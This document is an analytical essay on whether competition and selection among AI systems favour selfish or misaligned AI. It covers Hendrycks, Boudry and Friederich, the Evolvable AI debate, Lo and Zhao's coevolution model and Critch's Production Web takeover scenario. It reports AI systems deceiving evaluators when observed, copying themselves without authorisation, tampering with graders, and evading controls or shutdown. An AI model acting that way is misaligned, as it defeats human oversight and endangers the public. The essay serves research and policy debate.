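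Hendrycks thinks that this gives a stronger reason to fear misaligned agents. He says earlier writers relied on something going wrong in training, which might not happen. Selection follows from general conditions that AI development meets anyway, so he regards the danger as a question of degree. He proposes replacing instrumental convergence with "fitness convergence", the idea that competition will erode whatever AIs value apart from their own spread. He doubts the classic example of an AI that wants to turn the world into paperclips, because that obsession would put it at a disadvantage against rivals without it.

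If this argument is right, the competition premise would come close to passing the shared-premise test. Without competition, firms would have less reason to hand over decisions to AI, and there would be no rivalry to produce selfish agents. But a reader may accept that competition makes firms hand over decisions and still deny that it makes AI systems seek their own survival.

Hendrycks's broad definition of "selfish" hides this gap. An AI that takes over a job and does exactly what its owner wants is selfish by this definition, but it is not misaligned. A world full of such systems would fit the structural account and contain no rebellious agent. To reach the agent-centred account, Hendrycks needs the stronger conclusion that AIs will act for themselves *against* their owners. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute this conclusion.

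### Degrees of Darwinism

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accept the first premise but argue that it establishes too little, since processes that meet Lewontin's conditions can differ enormously. To describe the differences, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", in which he places evolving populations. Each dimension is one way a process can be more or less like the standard case of animals evolving in the wild.

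One dimension is the accuracy of copying, which also affects where new variants come from. In animals and plants, they come from mutation. Computers can copy files almost perfectly, and Hendrycks does not say whether new variants of AI would come from accidents or deliberate design. Another dimension is the smoothness of the "fitness landscape", meaning whether small changes in design bring small changes in success. A lineage can improve step by step on a smooth landscape, while most small steps on a rugged one bring no improvement. It also matters whether success depends on an individual's own traits or on luck, and how much rivals borrow from one another.

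These differences make it harder to apply predictions from biology to AI, though they do not show that AI will be safe. The reply depends mostly on one further dimension, how far intelligent beings direct the process. They can choose which variants to try and which to keep. Boudry and Friederich regard the second choice as more important, because even random variants will produce a tame population if somebody keeps only the tame ones.

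### The breeder and the dog

Fierce competition among dogs has favoured meekness. Dogs differ in temperament, their pups resemble them, and some leave far more descendants than others, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Selection is also harsh, since owners often put down dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding. As a result, most dogs are friendly and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" between premises. In the first premise he uses the minimal sense, which includes a breeder choosing puppies. In the third he relies on what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses and organisms survive as best they can. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but if AI development meets only the minimal conditions, we can't infer whether its products will be selfish. Both premises may therefore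 be true, each in its own sense, without supporting the conclusion.

In their view, a species is domesticated to the extent that humans control its reproduction. Cats are only half domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. An animal that escapes human control and breeds by itself is feral. By this standard AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not arise because GPT-4 reproduced more successfully than its rivals in the wild. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise predicts that humans will keep control at first, by deciding which systems receive computing power.

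Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AIs for killing efficiently would have domesticated them in this technical sense. Breeding also does not always remove wild instincts. Boudry notes in his summary of the paper that sheep and pigs still resist slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. They inherited that instinct from wild ancestors. AI systems have no such ancestors, although language models do learn from an enormous amount of text written by humans, who evolved in the wild.

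One could still describe any successful breed as selfish. The genes of cocker spaniels have spread by giving dogs floppy ears and soft fur, which "manipulate" humans into breeding more of them. Boudry and Friederich think this description is technically correct but adds nothing, because the breeder's wishes already explain the traits. They would call an AI selfish only if it had some awareness of its own situation and its continued existence was among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted.

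Much of the disagreement comes from this difference in definition. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with the two philosophers because developers select AI for usefulness. This selection will probably produce a system that slavishly pleases its users, which the paper calls the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks predicts the same flattery, but lists it among the traits that help an AI spread whether or not they benefit the user. An AI that keeps a sick user by telling him he is healthy is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, because it benefits by harming him, but not in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because it has no wish to outlive anyone.

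### Must a deceiver already be selfish?

Hendrycks responds to the objection that people will weed out selfish AIs by arguing that they will miss the ones that behave well under observation. He gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted its cars with software that lowered emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that societies have punished bullies for thousands of generations without eliminating the tendency to bully, because would-be bullies restrain themselves when they might get caught.

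Boudry and Friederich answer that this threatens to make the argument circular. An AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, but the argument was supposed to explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian story would need AIs to become slightly more selfish with each of many generations, without developers ever responding effectively, and they know of no good reason to expect this.

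The charge of circularity is only partly fair. Every explanation by selection assumes some initial variation. Darwin's wolf example starts with a few long-legged wolves, and that doesn't make it circular. Hendrycks can likewise start with a few selfish AIs if he can explain where they come from and why they spread.

He does suggest where they might come from. Some owners will constrain their systems only loosely, and an adaptive system with slight selfish tendencies may discover after its release that selfishness helps with its other goals. The second suggestion, however, is instrumental convergence. If it works, it works even in a single system without rivals, and selection acts only afterwards.

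The spread of selfish AIs is harder to explain, because concealment protects a trait from removal but gives it no advantage. A selfish AI that perfectly imitates a docile one will please developers just as much, so its share of the population will not change. To increase its share, it must also do better at something developers reward.

Extending the two-type rule shows what fraction of selfish systems developers must catch to stop the trait from spreading. Suppose selfish systems would leave (1 + *s*) times as many copies as ordinary ones if nobody inspected them, and developers catch and discard a fraction *d* of them in each generation. The ratio of selfish to ordinary systems is then multiplied by (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*), so the trait spreads only if *d* is less than *s*/(1 + *s*). If selfish systems would leave 10% more copies, developers need to catch about 9% of them. If they would leave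 twice as many, developers need to catch half.

So inspection does not have to be perfect, which favours Boudry and Friederich. But *d* may not stay constant. Developers catch the clumsy deceivers first, and those that remain are better at hiding, so a test that removes most selfish systems today may remove few of their descendants. Boudry and Friederich found no reason to expect this gradual build-up, but it could happen if developers kept using the same test. The more often they change the test, the less likely it becomes.

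Circularity is not a problem for behavioural selfishness. Some flowers evolved to attract male pollinators by resembling female insects, without first having any intent to deceive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that gives a similar example with AI. Twenty agents received a new arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They all ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

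In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for every wrong answer, so they had to be right four times out of five to break even. Over the 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, there was no fine for wrong answers, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Since working out an answer takes tokens, the surviving agents had instructions that discouraged it. One set of instructions began "You are a silent calculator". Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

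No agent planned the collapse, as the agents did not know the rules of their market, received no feedback and had no memory. Chance changes in the instructions do not easily explain it either. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although this rise was not statistically significant. The researchers compare the cheap and useless agents to the selfish ones that Hendrycks describes.

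The experiment supports Hendrycks on a limited point, since selection produced a harmful trait that no agent wanted and no rule directly rewarded. It supports Boudry and Friederich at least as much, because the same model became careful or careless depending on what the market paid for, and a customer who checked the sums would have stopped the decline. Giving a wrong answer is also very different from resisting shutdown, and the results don't show whether selection could give an AI a goal of its own.

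### Breeders who cannot see and cannot wait

Hendrycks has two further answers to the comparison with dogs. One is that the breeders of AI can measure whether a system reaches its goals but know little about how it does so. They will copy the most successful systems even if some succeed by means nobody has noticed. Darwin made a similar point about breeding in general, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters".

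They reply that breeders produced docile animals for thousands of years while knowing nothing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but such accidents did not make crops or livestock more selfish.

Selecting for good behaviour works well with animals that cannot fake it. A puppy that is gentle with the breeder will probably be gentle with children too, because it does not know what the breeder is looking for. An AI system that recognises a test may behave differently during it than afterwards. The comparison with dogs therefore becomes less reassuring as AI systems learn more about how people select them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with such knowledge would try to subvert its domestication. Opacity makes that easier, but it does not explain why the system was selfish to begin with.

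The other answer, according to Hendrycks, is that people who are formally in charge often choose whatever keeps them competitive. He sees little point in calling the process artificial selection if a developer selects an AI because a competitor would otherwise win. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition rewards whatever customers and regulators demand, which in aviation and nuclear power included safety. In his summary, Boudry extends the point to rival states. He argues that even a hostile government, which may want robots that kill its enemies, would not want robots that turn on their makers.

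That is a good reply, but it covers only harm to the buyer. A company has strong reason to reject an AI that steals from it, and much less reason to reject one that deceives regulators or cheats a competitor's customers on the company's behalf.

Competition may also weaken the effort to keep AI aligned. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a theoretical study, treats this effort as a public good when everybody shares the benefits equally but those who make the effort bear the burden. Selection then favours people who leave the effort to others, so people would lose interest in keeping AI aligned even though they all wanted the results.

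Hendrycks's two answers are more persuasive together. Developers in a hurry inspect less, which lowers *d* in the formula, and reward results more heavily, which may raise *s* for systems that get results by hidden means. Competition could then spread a selfish trait that developers would have removed with more time. This would link the two accounts, because structural pressure could produce a misaligned agent. But the link exists only for certain values of *s* and *d*, and Hendrycks estimates neither. Without those estimates, his argument supports the prediction that AIs will serve their owners at other people's expense much better than it supports the prediction that they will serve themselves.

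### What both sides grant

Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of the argument. If very capable AIs copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off or reprogram them. Boudry and Friederich use an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army breeds the ultimate soldier in "Robotic Park", a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them. The winners reproduce, and each generation is faster and deadlier than the last.

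They doubt that an escape from human control would necessarily lead there. Highly intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind competition, as humans have begun to do with crops and livestock. Planning would spare the AIs much wasteful conflict, but it might not protect humans, since a planned successor need not be any kinder to people than an evolved one.

The exchange brought the two critics' views somewhat closer together. Friederich had been more worried about AI than Boudry. He now worries less about selfish AIs evolving, though he still fears other kinds of disaster. Boudry takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously than he used to. He defended the distinction between breeding and ferality again in *Quillette* and in a 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

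## How control over copying changes what selection favours

Boudry's opponents in that exchange, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, accept most of his distinction but are much more worried than he is. Their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings* in April 2026, describes two ways AI systems might undergo Darwinian evolution. In the breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, systems compete in an open environment, and those that spread best become common whether or not anybody wants them. These correspond roughly to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral.

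### Bred software and wild software

Programmers have bred software since the 1960s. In one current method, they test several versions of a language model's prompt, make altered copies of the best, and repeat the process for many rounds. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions a more ambitious case, AutoML-Zero, in which short programs made of basic mathematical operations evolved until they used some already known core ideas of machine learning. The people running such projects write the tests and can stop the process at any time.

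Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago, had no test to decide which programs were copied. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Soon some became parasites, skipping the resource-intensive steps of copying and taking what they needed from their neighbours. The neighbours evolved resistance, and then other programs began to exploit the parasites. Groups of cooperating programs also arose, and cheats invaded them. Müller and his co-authors conclude that selfish behaviour is the default outcome in an ecosystem of this kind.

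Exploitation does not require intelligence, since Tierra's programs were far too simple to plan anything. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate mammals. Organisms can also do great harm without exploiting others. When cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, they made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life, although they gained nothing from doing so. For these reasons, Müller and his co-authors expect that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence.

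They also expect it to evolve faster than living things do. An animal's genes do not pass on what it has learned, but developers can write an AI system's learned improvements into its successors. Bacteria sometimes acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from another species, and an AI system might similarly find the code it needs in a public software library. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), considers this analysis sound. He is less sure that AI already resembles a "major transition", Szathmáry's term for rare reorganisations of life such as the origin of multicellular organisms, because the same trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

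An experimental program called the Darwin Gödel Machine lies between breeding and an ecosystem. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write software, picks one, has a language model produce a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Agents that get better at programming also get better at improving themselves. Müller and his co-authors think methods like this bring AI closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that humans chose the programming problems and so still decide which agents reproduce. He is right by the definition both sides use, but the developers no longer choose which variants to try, which is half of a breeder's work.

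### How breeding could go wrong

Müller and his co-authors think catastrophe is less likely in the breeder scenario, but they do not consider breeding safe. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. Developers, however, breed AI for cognitive ability. People control animals largely because they are cleverer than animals, so each successful round of breeding AI weakens the developers' control over it.

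Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that ability does not automatically bring a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only play chess, however strong it becomes. As a general system improves, it also gets better at persuading people and finding flaws in software. If it goes wrong for some reason other than its ability, those skills will make it harder to stop.

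Testing is also a weak point, because developers judge a complex system mainly by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare disaster. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 trials have only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. Such a flaw can harm more people than one badly bred dog can, because developers may run millions of copies of a popular AI system.

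The breeders may also want different things. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify the model. Users may then select for qualities the developer tried to remove. A social media platform may favour whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal whatever gets past a filter. Müller and his co-authors say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

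Boudry disagrees, because medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of people acting separately. Breeders with different tastes pull a species in different directions, so he thinks they are less likely to produce one dominant and selfish type. If a criminal breeds an AI for attack, he argues, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions rather than from blind evolution. That is a fair reply as long as the criminal can still withdraw the system, but it no longer applies once the system can go on copying itself without them.

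*Evolvable AI* argues that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI would select most strongly for systems that can get around it, just as widespread use of antibiotics leads to resistant bacteria because those are the ones that survive. The paper therefore calls for central human control over AI reproduction that is, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete".

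They propose that a human approve each deployment and any step that would let a system host itself. Reviewers would trace where modifications and mergers of models came from, much as breeders keep pedigrees. Regular tests for deception would make deceptive systems less likely to spread. Governments would license developers and require audits. None of these measures would give complete control, and a central authority has little control over models whose weights are already public.

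### The dispute about how near the danger is

Boudry objects in the *Proceedings* that *Evolvable AI* overstates how close AI is to evolving without human control. *Evolvable AI* asks whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", and he thinks the comparison counts against the paper's own argument. The virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas humans have controlled the reproduction of AI systems from the start.

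In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that Boudry misread the comparison. They meant that people knew beforehand how new diseases could pass from animals to humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against grave and irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they want policy to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

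On how soon the danger might arrive, Müller and colleagues note that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, sometimes without authorisation. They do not attribute this copying to evolution but think it could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. Deception could do the same, whether it evolved or came from training, because a system that can manipulate people may get them to help it spread.

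Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that precaution has downsides too. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more air pollution from fossil fuels, which killed people. He grants that a stricter rule may be right where the possible damage is catastrophic. On deception, he argues that a moth with false eyes on its wings has something at stake, since its genes spread if the trick works. He sees only the appearance of deception in a deployed language model, because nothing about its future depends on whether it deceives anyone.

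The contrast with the moth holds for a single conversation but is less convincing for a series of models. Developers keep and build on the models that score well, and a model can raise its score by deceiving an evaluator. Boudry argues that companies notice this deception and train it away in the next release. The outcome therefore depends, again, on how much of it they catch.

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race between people and these systems that neither side wins permanently, as with computer viruses, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with parasites assumes that AI would continue to need people. A parasite usually dies if it exterminates its hosts, but the cyanobacteria did not need the organisms they poisoned.

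Boudry nevertheless agrees with the other side on one policy, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Enforcing it would require a way to tell when a system has come too close to evolving by itself. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether the system can create new instances, whether changes persist in them, how new variants arise, what makes some variants do better, and what access the system has to the outside world. They would also require developers to keep lineage records and to link release decisions to fixed limits, such as a ban on systems that acquire computing power by themselves.

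### The request for a model

All these arguments rely heavily on analogies. The analogies to bacteria, dogs and chess programs support different conclusions, and an analogy cannot establish how much control is enough. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar complaint about Hendrycks in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen could not understand why someone so confident had not built a formal model, as biologists and economists routinely do.

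Cowen wanted the model to include the fact that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor. He therefore expected AIs to evolve to please, at least at first. He also wanted it to include people's ability to offer AIs terms that reward good work, as employers do, and to stop investing in those that shirk.

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have since built a model that includes the first fact and a simple version of the second. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, they ask when natural selection among AI systems would favour helping humans, even though helping uses resources that could go towards making more copies.

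The basic unit of the model is an *instance*, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one company's model family, form a *lineage*. A *generation* is one round of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

A *self-directed* instance spends all its earnings on making more instances. An *aligned* instance spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to humans, such as public health work. The lineage's aligned share, *f*, is the probability that any one of its instances is aligned. Like Hendrycks's "selfish", these terms describe behaviour rather than motives, so an AI that spent all its revenue on copies because its owner told it to would be self-directed but not misaligned.

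In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* instances and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*). But with probability *p*, the whole lineage suffers a shared failure, because all its instances depend on the same weights, data centres or power supply. Each instance can then restore *A* instances without help, and humans restore a further *H* if they repair it. They repair aligned instances with probability *q* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *q*, so their targeting is perfect at *q* = 1 and random at *q* = 0.5.

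Growth compounds, so a lineage that doubles nine times and then loses everything ends with nothing, however good its average looks. For this reason, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average *logarithm* of growth. If humans offer no rewards in normal times, that average is

*G*(*f*) = *p* ln[*A* + *H*(1 − *q* + (2*q* − 1)*f*)] + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *cf*)].

The part for shared failures rises with *f* as long as humans target better than chance, while the part for normal generations falls with *f* because helping has some disadvantage. Selection favours the value of *f* that best balances the two.

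### Helping humans as insurance

Lo and Zhao simulate a case with a 5% chance of failure (*p* = 0.05), a 10% cost of helping (*c* = 0.1), perfect targeting (*q* = 1) and no self-repair (*A* = 0). They also set *m* = 2 and *H* = 1, so the formula becomes 0.05 ln *f* + 0.95 ln[2(1 − 0.1*f*)]. It is highest at *f* = 0.5, where 0.05/*f* = 0.095/(1 − 0.1*f*). The table compares the six lineages in their simulation.

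| Aligned share | Growth in a normal generation | Growth after a shared failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2.00 | × 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.10 | × 1.705 |
| 25% | × 1.95 | × 0.25 | × 1.760 |
| 50% | × 1.90 | × 0.50 | × 1.777 |
| 75% | × 1.85 | × 0.75 | × 1.768 |
| 100% | × 1.80 | × 1.00 | × 1.748 |

The wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest in 19 generations out of 20 and has the most offspring on average, 1.90 per instance against 1.83 for the half-aligned lineage. But it has no claim on human help, so the first shared failure destroys it. Helping humans slows a lineage's growth in normal generations but secures their help after a shared failure. The fully aligned lineage gives up more growth than this extra protection is worth, so the half-aligned lineage gains about 1.7% on it per generation. If the two started from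 equal numbers, the half-aligned lineage would be ten times as large after about 138 generations.

Selection can favour alignment even if no instance cares about people or knows that its help serves as insurance. But it does not favour a lineage merely for making humanity richer or better at repairing computers. If people repair every AI alike, lineages that gave no help benefit just as much and keep the resources they would have used to help. In that case, at *q* = 0.5, selection favours zero alignment.

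Rewards in normal times can remove the need for insurance. Suppose humans add a fraction *B* to the normal output of the instances they favour, with the same accuracy *q*. Full alignment is best whenever (2*q* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. This condition has the same form as the rule for helping relatives, with accurate targeting in place of kinship. If helping reduces an instance's output by 10%, a 10% reward is enough when targeting is perfect, but a 20% reward is needed when targeting is right three times out of four. The result supports Cowen's suspicion that human choices could change the answer.

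### How the sign changes

Without rewards, the share that selection favours is

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/(2*q* − 1),

or zero if this is negative and 100% if it is more than 1. The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance. Repairs that go to self-directed instances by mistake reduce it, and so does the lineage's ability to repair itself. With the same 5% chance of failure and 10% cost, the formula gives these shares:

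| Accuracy of human targeting | No self-repair | Self-repair at 20% of human capacity | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 12% | 0% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lineages compete in every cell, and helping puts them at the same disadvantage in each. The cells differ in how far humans control which instances return after a failure. A lineage that helps a little gains on one that does not help at all if humans have enough control and use it accurately; otherwise it loses ground. Competition among AI systems can therefore select either for or against helping humans, depending on who controls copying.

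The boundary between the two can be easy to cross. In this example, selection stops favouring any alignment once human accuracy falls below about 74%, or once self-repair exceeds about 53% of human capacity. If failures become rarer, with *p* at 2%, even perfect targeting sustains an aligned share of only 20%, and that share disappears when self-repair reaches about a fifth of human capacity. Making AI infrastructure more reliable would weaken the incentive to help people, because a lineage that seldom fails has little need for their help.

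A lineage can become less dependent on humans in two ways. First, it can put resources into repairing itself instead of helping people, and selection will favour whichever use gives more recovery for the same resources. In this version of the model, as self-repair technology improves, the favoured aligned share drops to zero suddenly, rather than gradually, when self-repair becomes the more effective use. Second, a lineage can grow. If humans have a fixed capacity for repairs, a larger AI population leaves less for each instance, so alignment brings less protection against failure. When AI can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears permanently. In a simulation where it could not, failures repeatedly reduced the population, and alignment returned each time.

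Accurate targeting may not last either, because it is a public good when people who never check AI systems also benefit from it. Lo and Zhao also consider the case where people who check keep some of the benefit. Checking can then survive, but only if enough people already do it, because a few careful customers have no effect on which AIs spread. Above that critical mass, more checking produces more helpful AI, which makes checking more worthwhile. Below it, the same feedback makes checking decline.

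The model treats careful checking as a trait that spreads or dies out over human generations, each as long as 25 to 120 AI generations. Incentives could cause or solve the problem much sooner. People could stop checking if it came to seem a waste of time, and a government can pay inspectors without waiting for a more careful population to evolve.

### How much help is enough

Even if selection favours some aligned activity, people may need more of it. In the model, the human population grows at its own rate, plus the benefit from aligned activity and minus the harm from self-directed activity. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If they can grow without limit and aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, people need an aligned share of more than one third.

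The example with perfect targeting shows how narrow the margin between human population growth and decline can be. With self-repair at 10% of human capacity, selection favours an aligned share of about 40%, and both populations grow. At 20%, the aligned share is 31%, and the human population eventually falls towards zero, even though that share of AI activity still benefits it. In both cases AI can grow without human help.

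An AI population that needs people to repair it is less dangerous. As the number of people falls, they make fewer repairs, so each failure shrinks the AI population more. Its influence then falls, and humans never die out. This supports Boudry's comparison with parasites, but only for AI that still depends on its human hosts. Once AI can sustain itself, human decline makes human help even less valuable, and alignment falls with it.

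The outcome can then depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times from the same starting point but with different sequences of failures. Within ten human generations, AI became aligned enough for lasting human growth in 52% of the runs. In one of these, five early failures held back the AI population while human repair capacity grew. In a run that ended in human decline, only one failure happened early, and AI became abundant too soon.

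Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of values for the burden of helping, the frequency of failures and other quantities. Without rewards or self-repair, selection favoured an aligned share high enough for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations. Rewards worth 20% of normal output raised this to 36.4%. Nobody has good measurements of these quantities, so the percentages reflect the ranges Lo and Zhao chose and are not forecasts. The large effect of rewards is more informative, because it comes from a change in what people do.

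### When people punish self-direction

Humans can also restrict the copying of systems that they judge to be self-directed. In the model, this penalty must be strong enough to put self-direction at a greater disadvantage than helping. But evaluators mistakenly penalise some genuinely helpful systems too. A harsher penalty makes these mistakes more harmful to helpful systems, until systems that only appear to comply have the advantage. If evaluation is poor enough, no level of penalty makes selection favour genuine help.

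This partly confirms the argument from antibiotics, since strong but imperfect control can select for ways around it. It also gives a reason to doubt that control must be absolute, because in the model, an imperfect evaluator that applies a moderate penalty can still favour genuine help. Better evaluation widens the range of penalties that work. The danger of rewarding appearances also arises in practice. In a 2026 OpenAI evaluation that Lo and Zhao cite, about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

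The gains from controls on copying can erode once the controls end. Suppose people repair all AIs alike, helping people reduces an AI's copying by 5% per generation, and there are 50 AI generations to each human one. If failures are rare, a fully aligned lineage shrinks to about 8% of its former size relative to a self-directed one within one human generation. The decline can be much slower if people continue to target their repairs. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more throughout the first human generation, although it was falling towards 48%, 38% and 20%. Good behaviour soon after controls end would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

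### What carries the results

The insurance result depends on copies that behave differently from one another but share the same failures. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage whose instances all act alike in each generation. Such a lineage cannot hedge by having some instances help and others not, so selection favours either full alignment or none. In the numerical example with perfect targeting, their formula then allows full alignment only while self-repair stays below about 16% of human capacity, whereas the original version allowed some alignment up to 53%. Copies of one AI model share their weights, so the stricter limit may be more realistic.

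An advantage as small as 1.7% lasts only if copying is very faithful, and developers who retrain their models every few months may change them too much for that. Most of the results about human survival also assume that the AI population reaches its favoured share at once, but in the simulations it took between 12 and 45 human generations after controls ended to come close. Lo and Zhao also assume, rather than derive, that self-directed activity is harmful and that AI's influence grows as AI becomes more abundant. The extinction results follow only if both of these assumptions hold.

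The model's largest omission is the organisations that develop and repair AI. Its "humans" favour instances that benefit humanity, but after a real outage a company repairs the system that earns it money. Repairing the profitable system can work like accurate targeting if profit and public benefit usually coincide. It is no better than choosing at random if they are unrelated, and worse if harming outsiders is profitable. In that last case, selection would favour AI that harms people even though people still control copying.

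## How competition can displace humans step by step

The companies that Lo and Zhao's model leaves out repair AI systems and, like banks and governments, decide how many people to keep in charge of the work. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch describes how such organisations could hand one task after another to AI systems, each time for an understandable reason, until no human controlled the organisations.

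### A walk to a restaurant

A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people choosing the route at the front could swap places with those following at the back, and the group would still arrive.

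Critch thinks that, for some dangers from AI, aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them operate. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend away from a restaurant may do better to talk the whole group out of going than to talk the friend into leaving the group.

The walkers do not compete and nobody replaces them, so a process can be robust in this sense without competition or selection. Critch's "flash war" stories involve rivalry but no selection. Two countries each build a system that monitors the other's weapons. In one version, the system retaliates automatically when it detects an attack. In the other, human officers watch its output and have public orders to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, because each country had tried to deter a huge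 threat by making one of its own. Robust processes can also do good, and Critch welcomes a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with competing technology companies selling "management assistants". This software reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct staff and settle conflicts among them by itself. Companies that automate few of their decisions fall behind, which puts pressure on other companies to automate more.

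The most automated companies answer faster and can handle more deals, and they start to trade mainly with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the web develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

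Regulation fails for two reasons. Human-run banks are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, leaving auditors without a paper trail. The companies also sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm under antitrust law, where the test is whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

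By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

In one variant of Critch's story, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate to keep up with their customers, and governments demand regular reports on how each company's spending benefits society. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Some people call for a shutdown, but governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

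In every variant of the scenario, automation increases, human control shrinks and humans eventually die out, regardless of the order in which jobs disappear or how the banks behave. Critch attributes this to a control loop. Competitive pressure keeps pushing the economy towards faster production whichever job people try to keep for themselves, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm whichever window someone opens.

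The variants are a weaker test of robustness than they may seem, because Critch wrote all of them and made regulation fail each time. Better evidence would come from real cases in which people tried to stop such a process and it resumed. Critch does explain the failure in the variant with the reports, where a country that regulates alone loses business to others. An agreement among countries would remove that problem, but he does not explain there why they could not reach one. He acknowledges research showing that competition has sometimes raised standards, and that its effects are likely to differ between industries.

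### Banks that adapt and banks that fail

Critch says the process is the same whether automated competitors replace the banks or the banks choose to automate themselves. Replacement would be selection among banks, while choosing to automate would be a response to an incentive. He is right that banking ends up automated either way, and the rest of the story is ambiguous in the same way.

| Stage of the story | What incentives can do | What selection would add |
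|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt management software | Managers buy it to raise profits or because they fear their rivals | Companies that refuse shrink or close |
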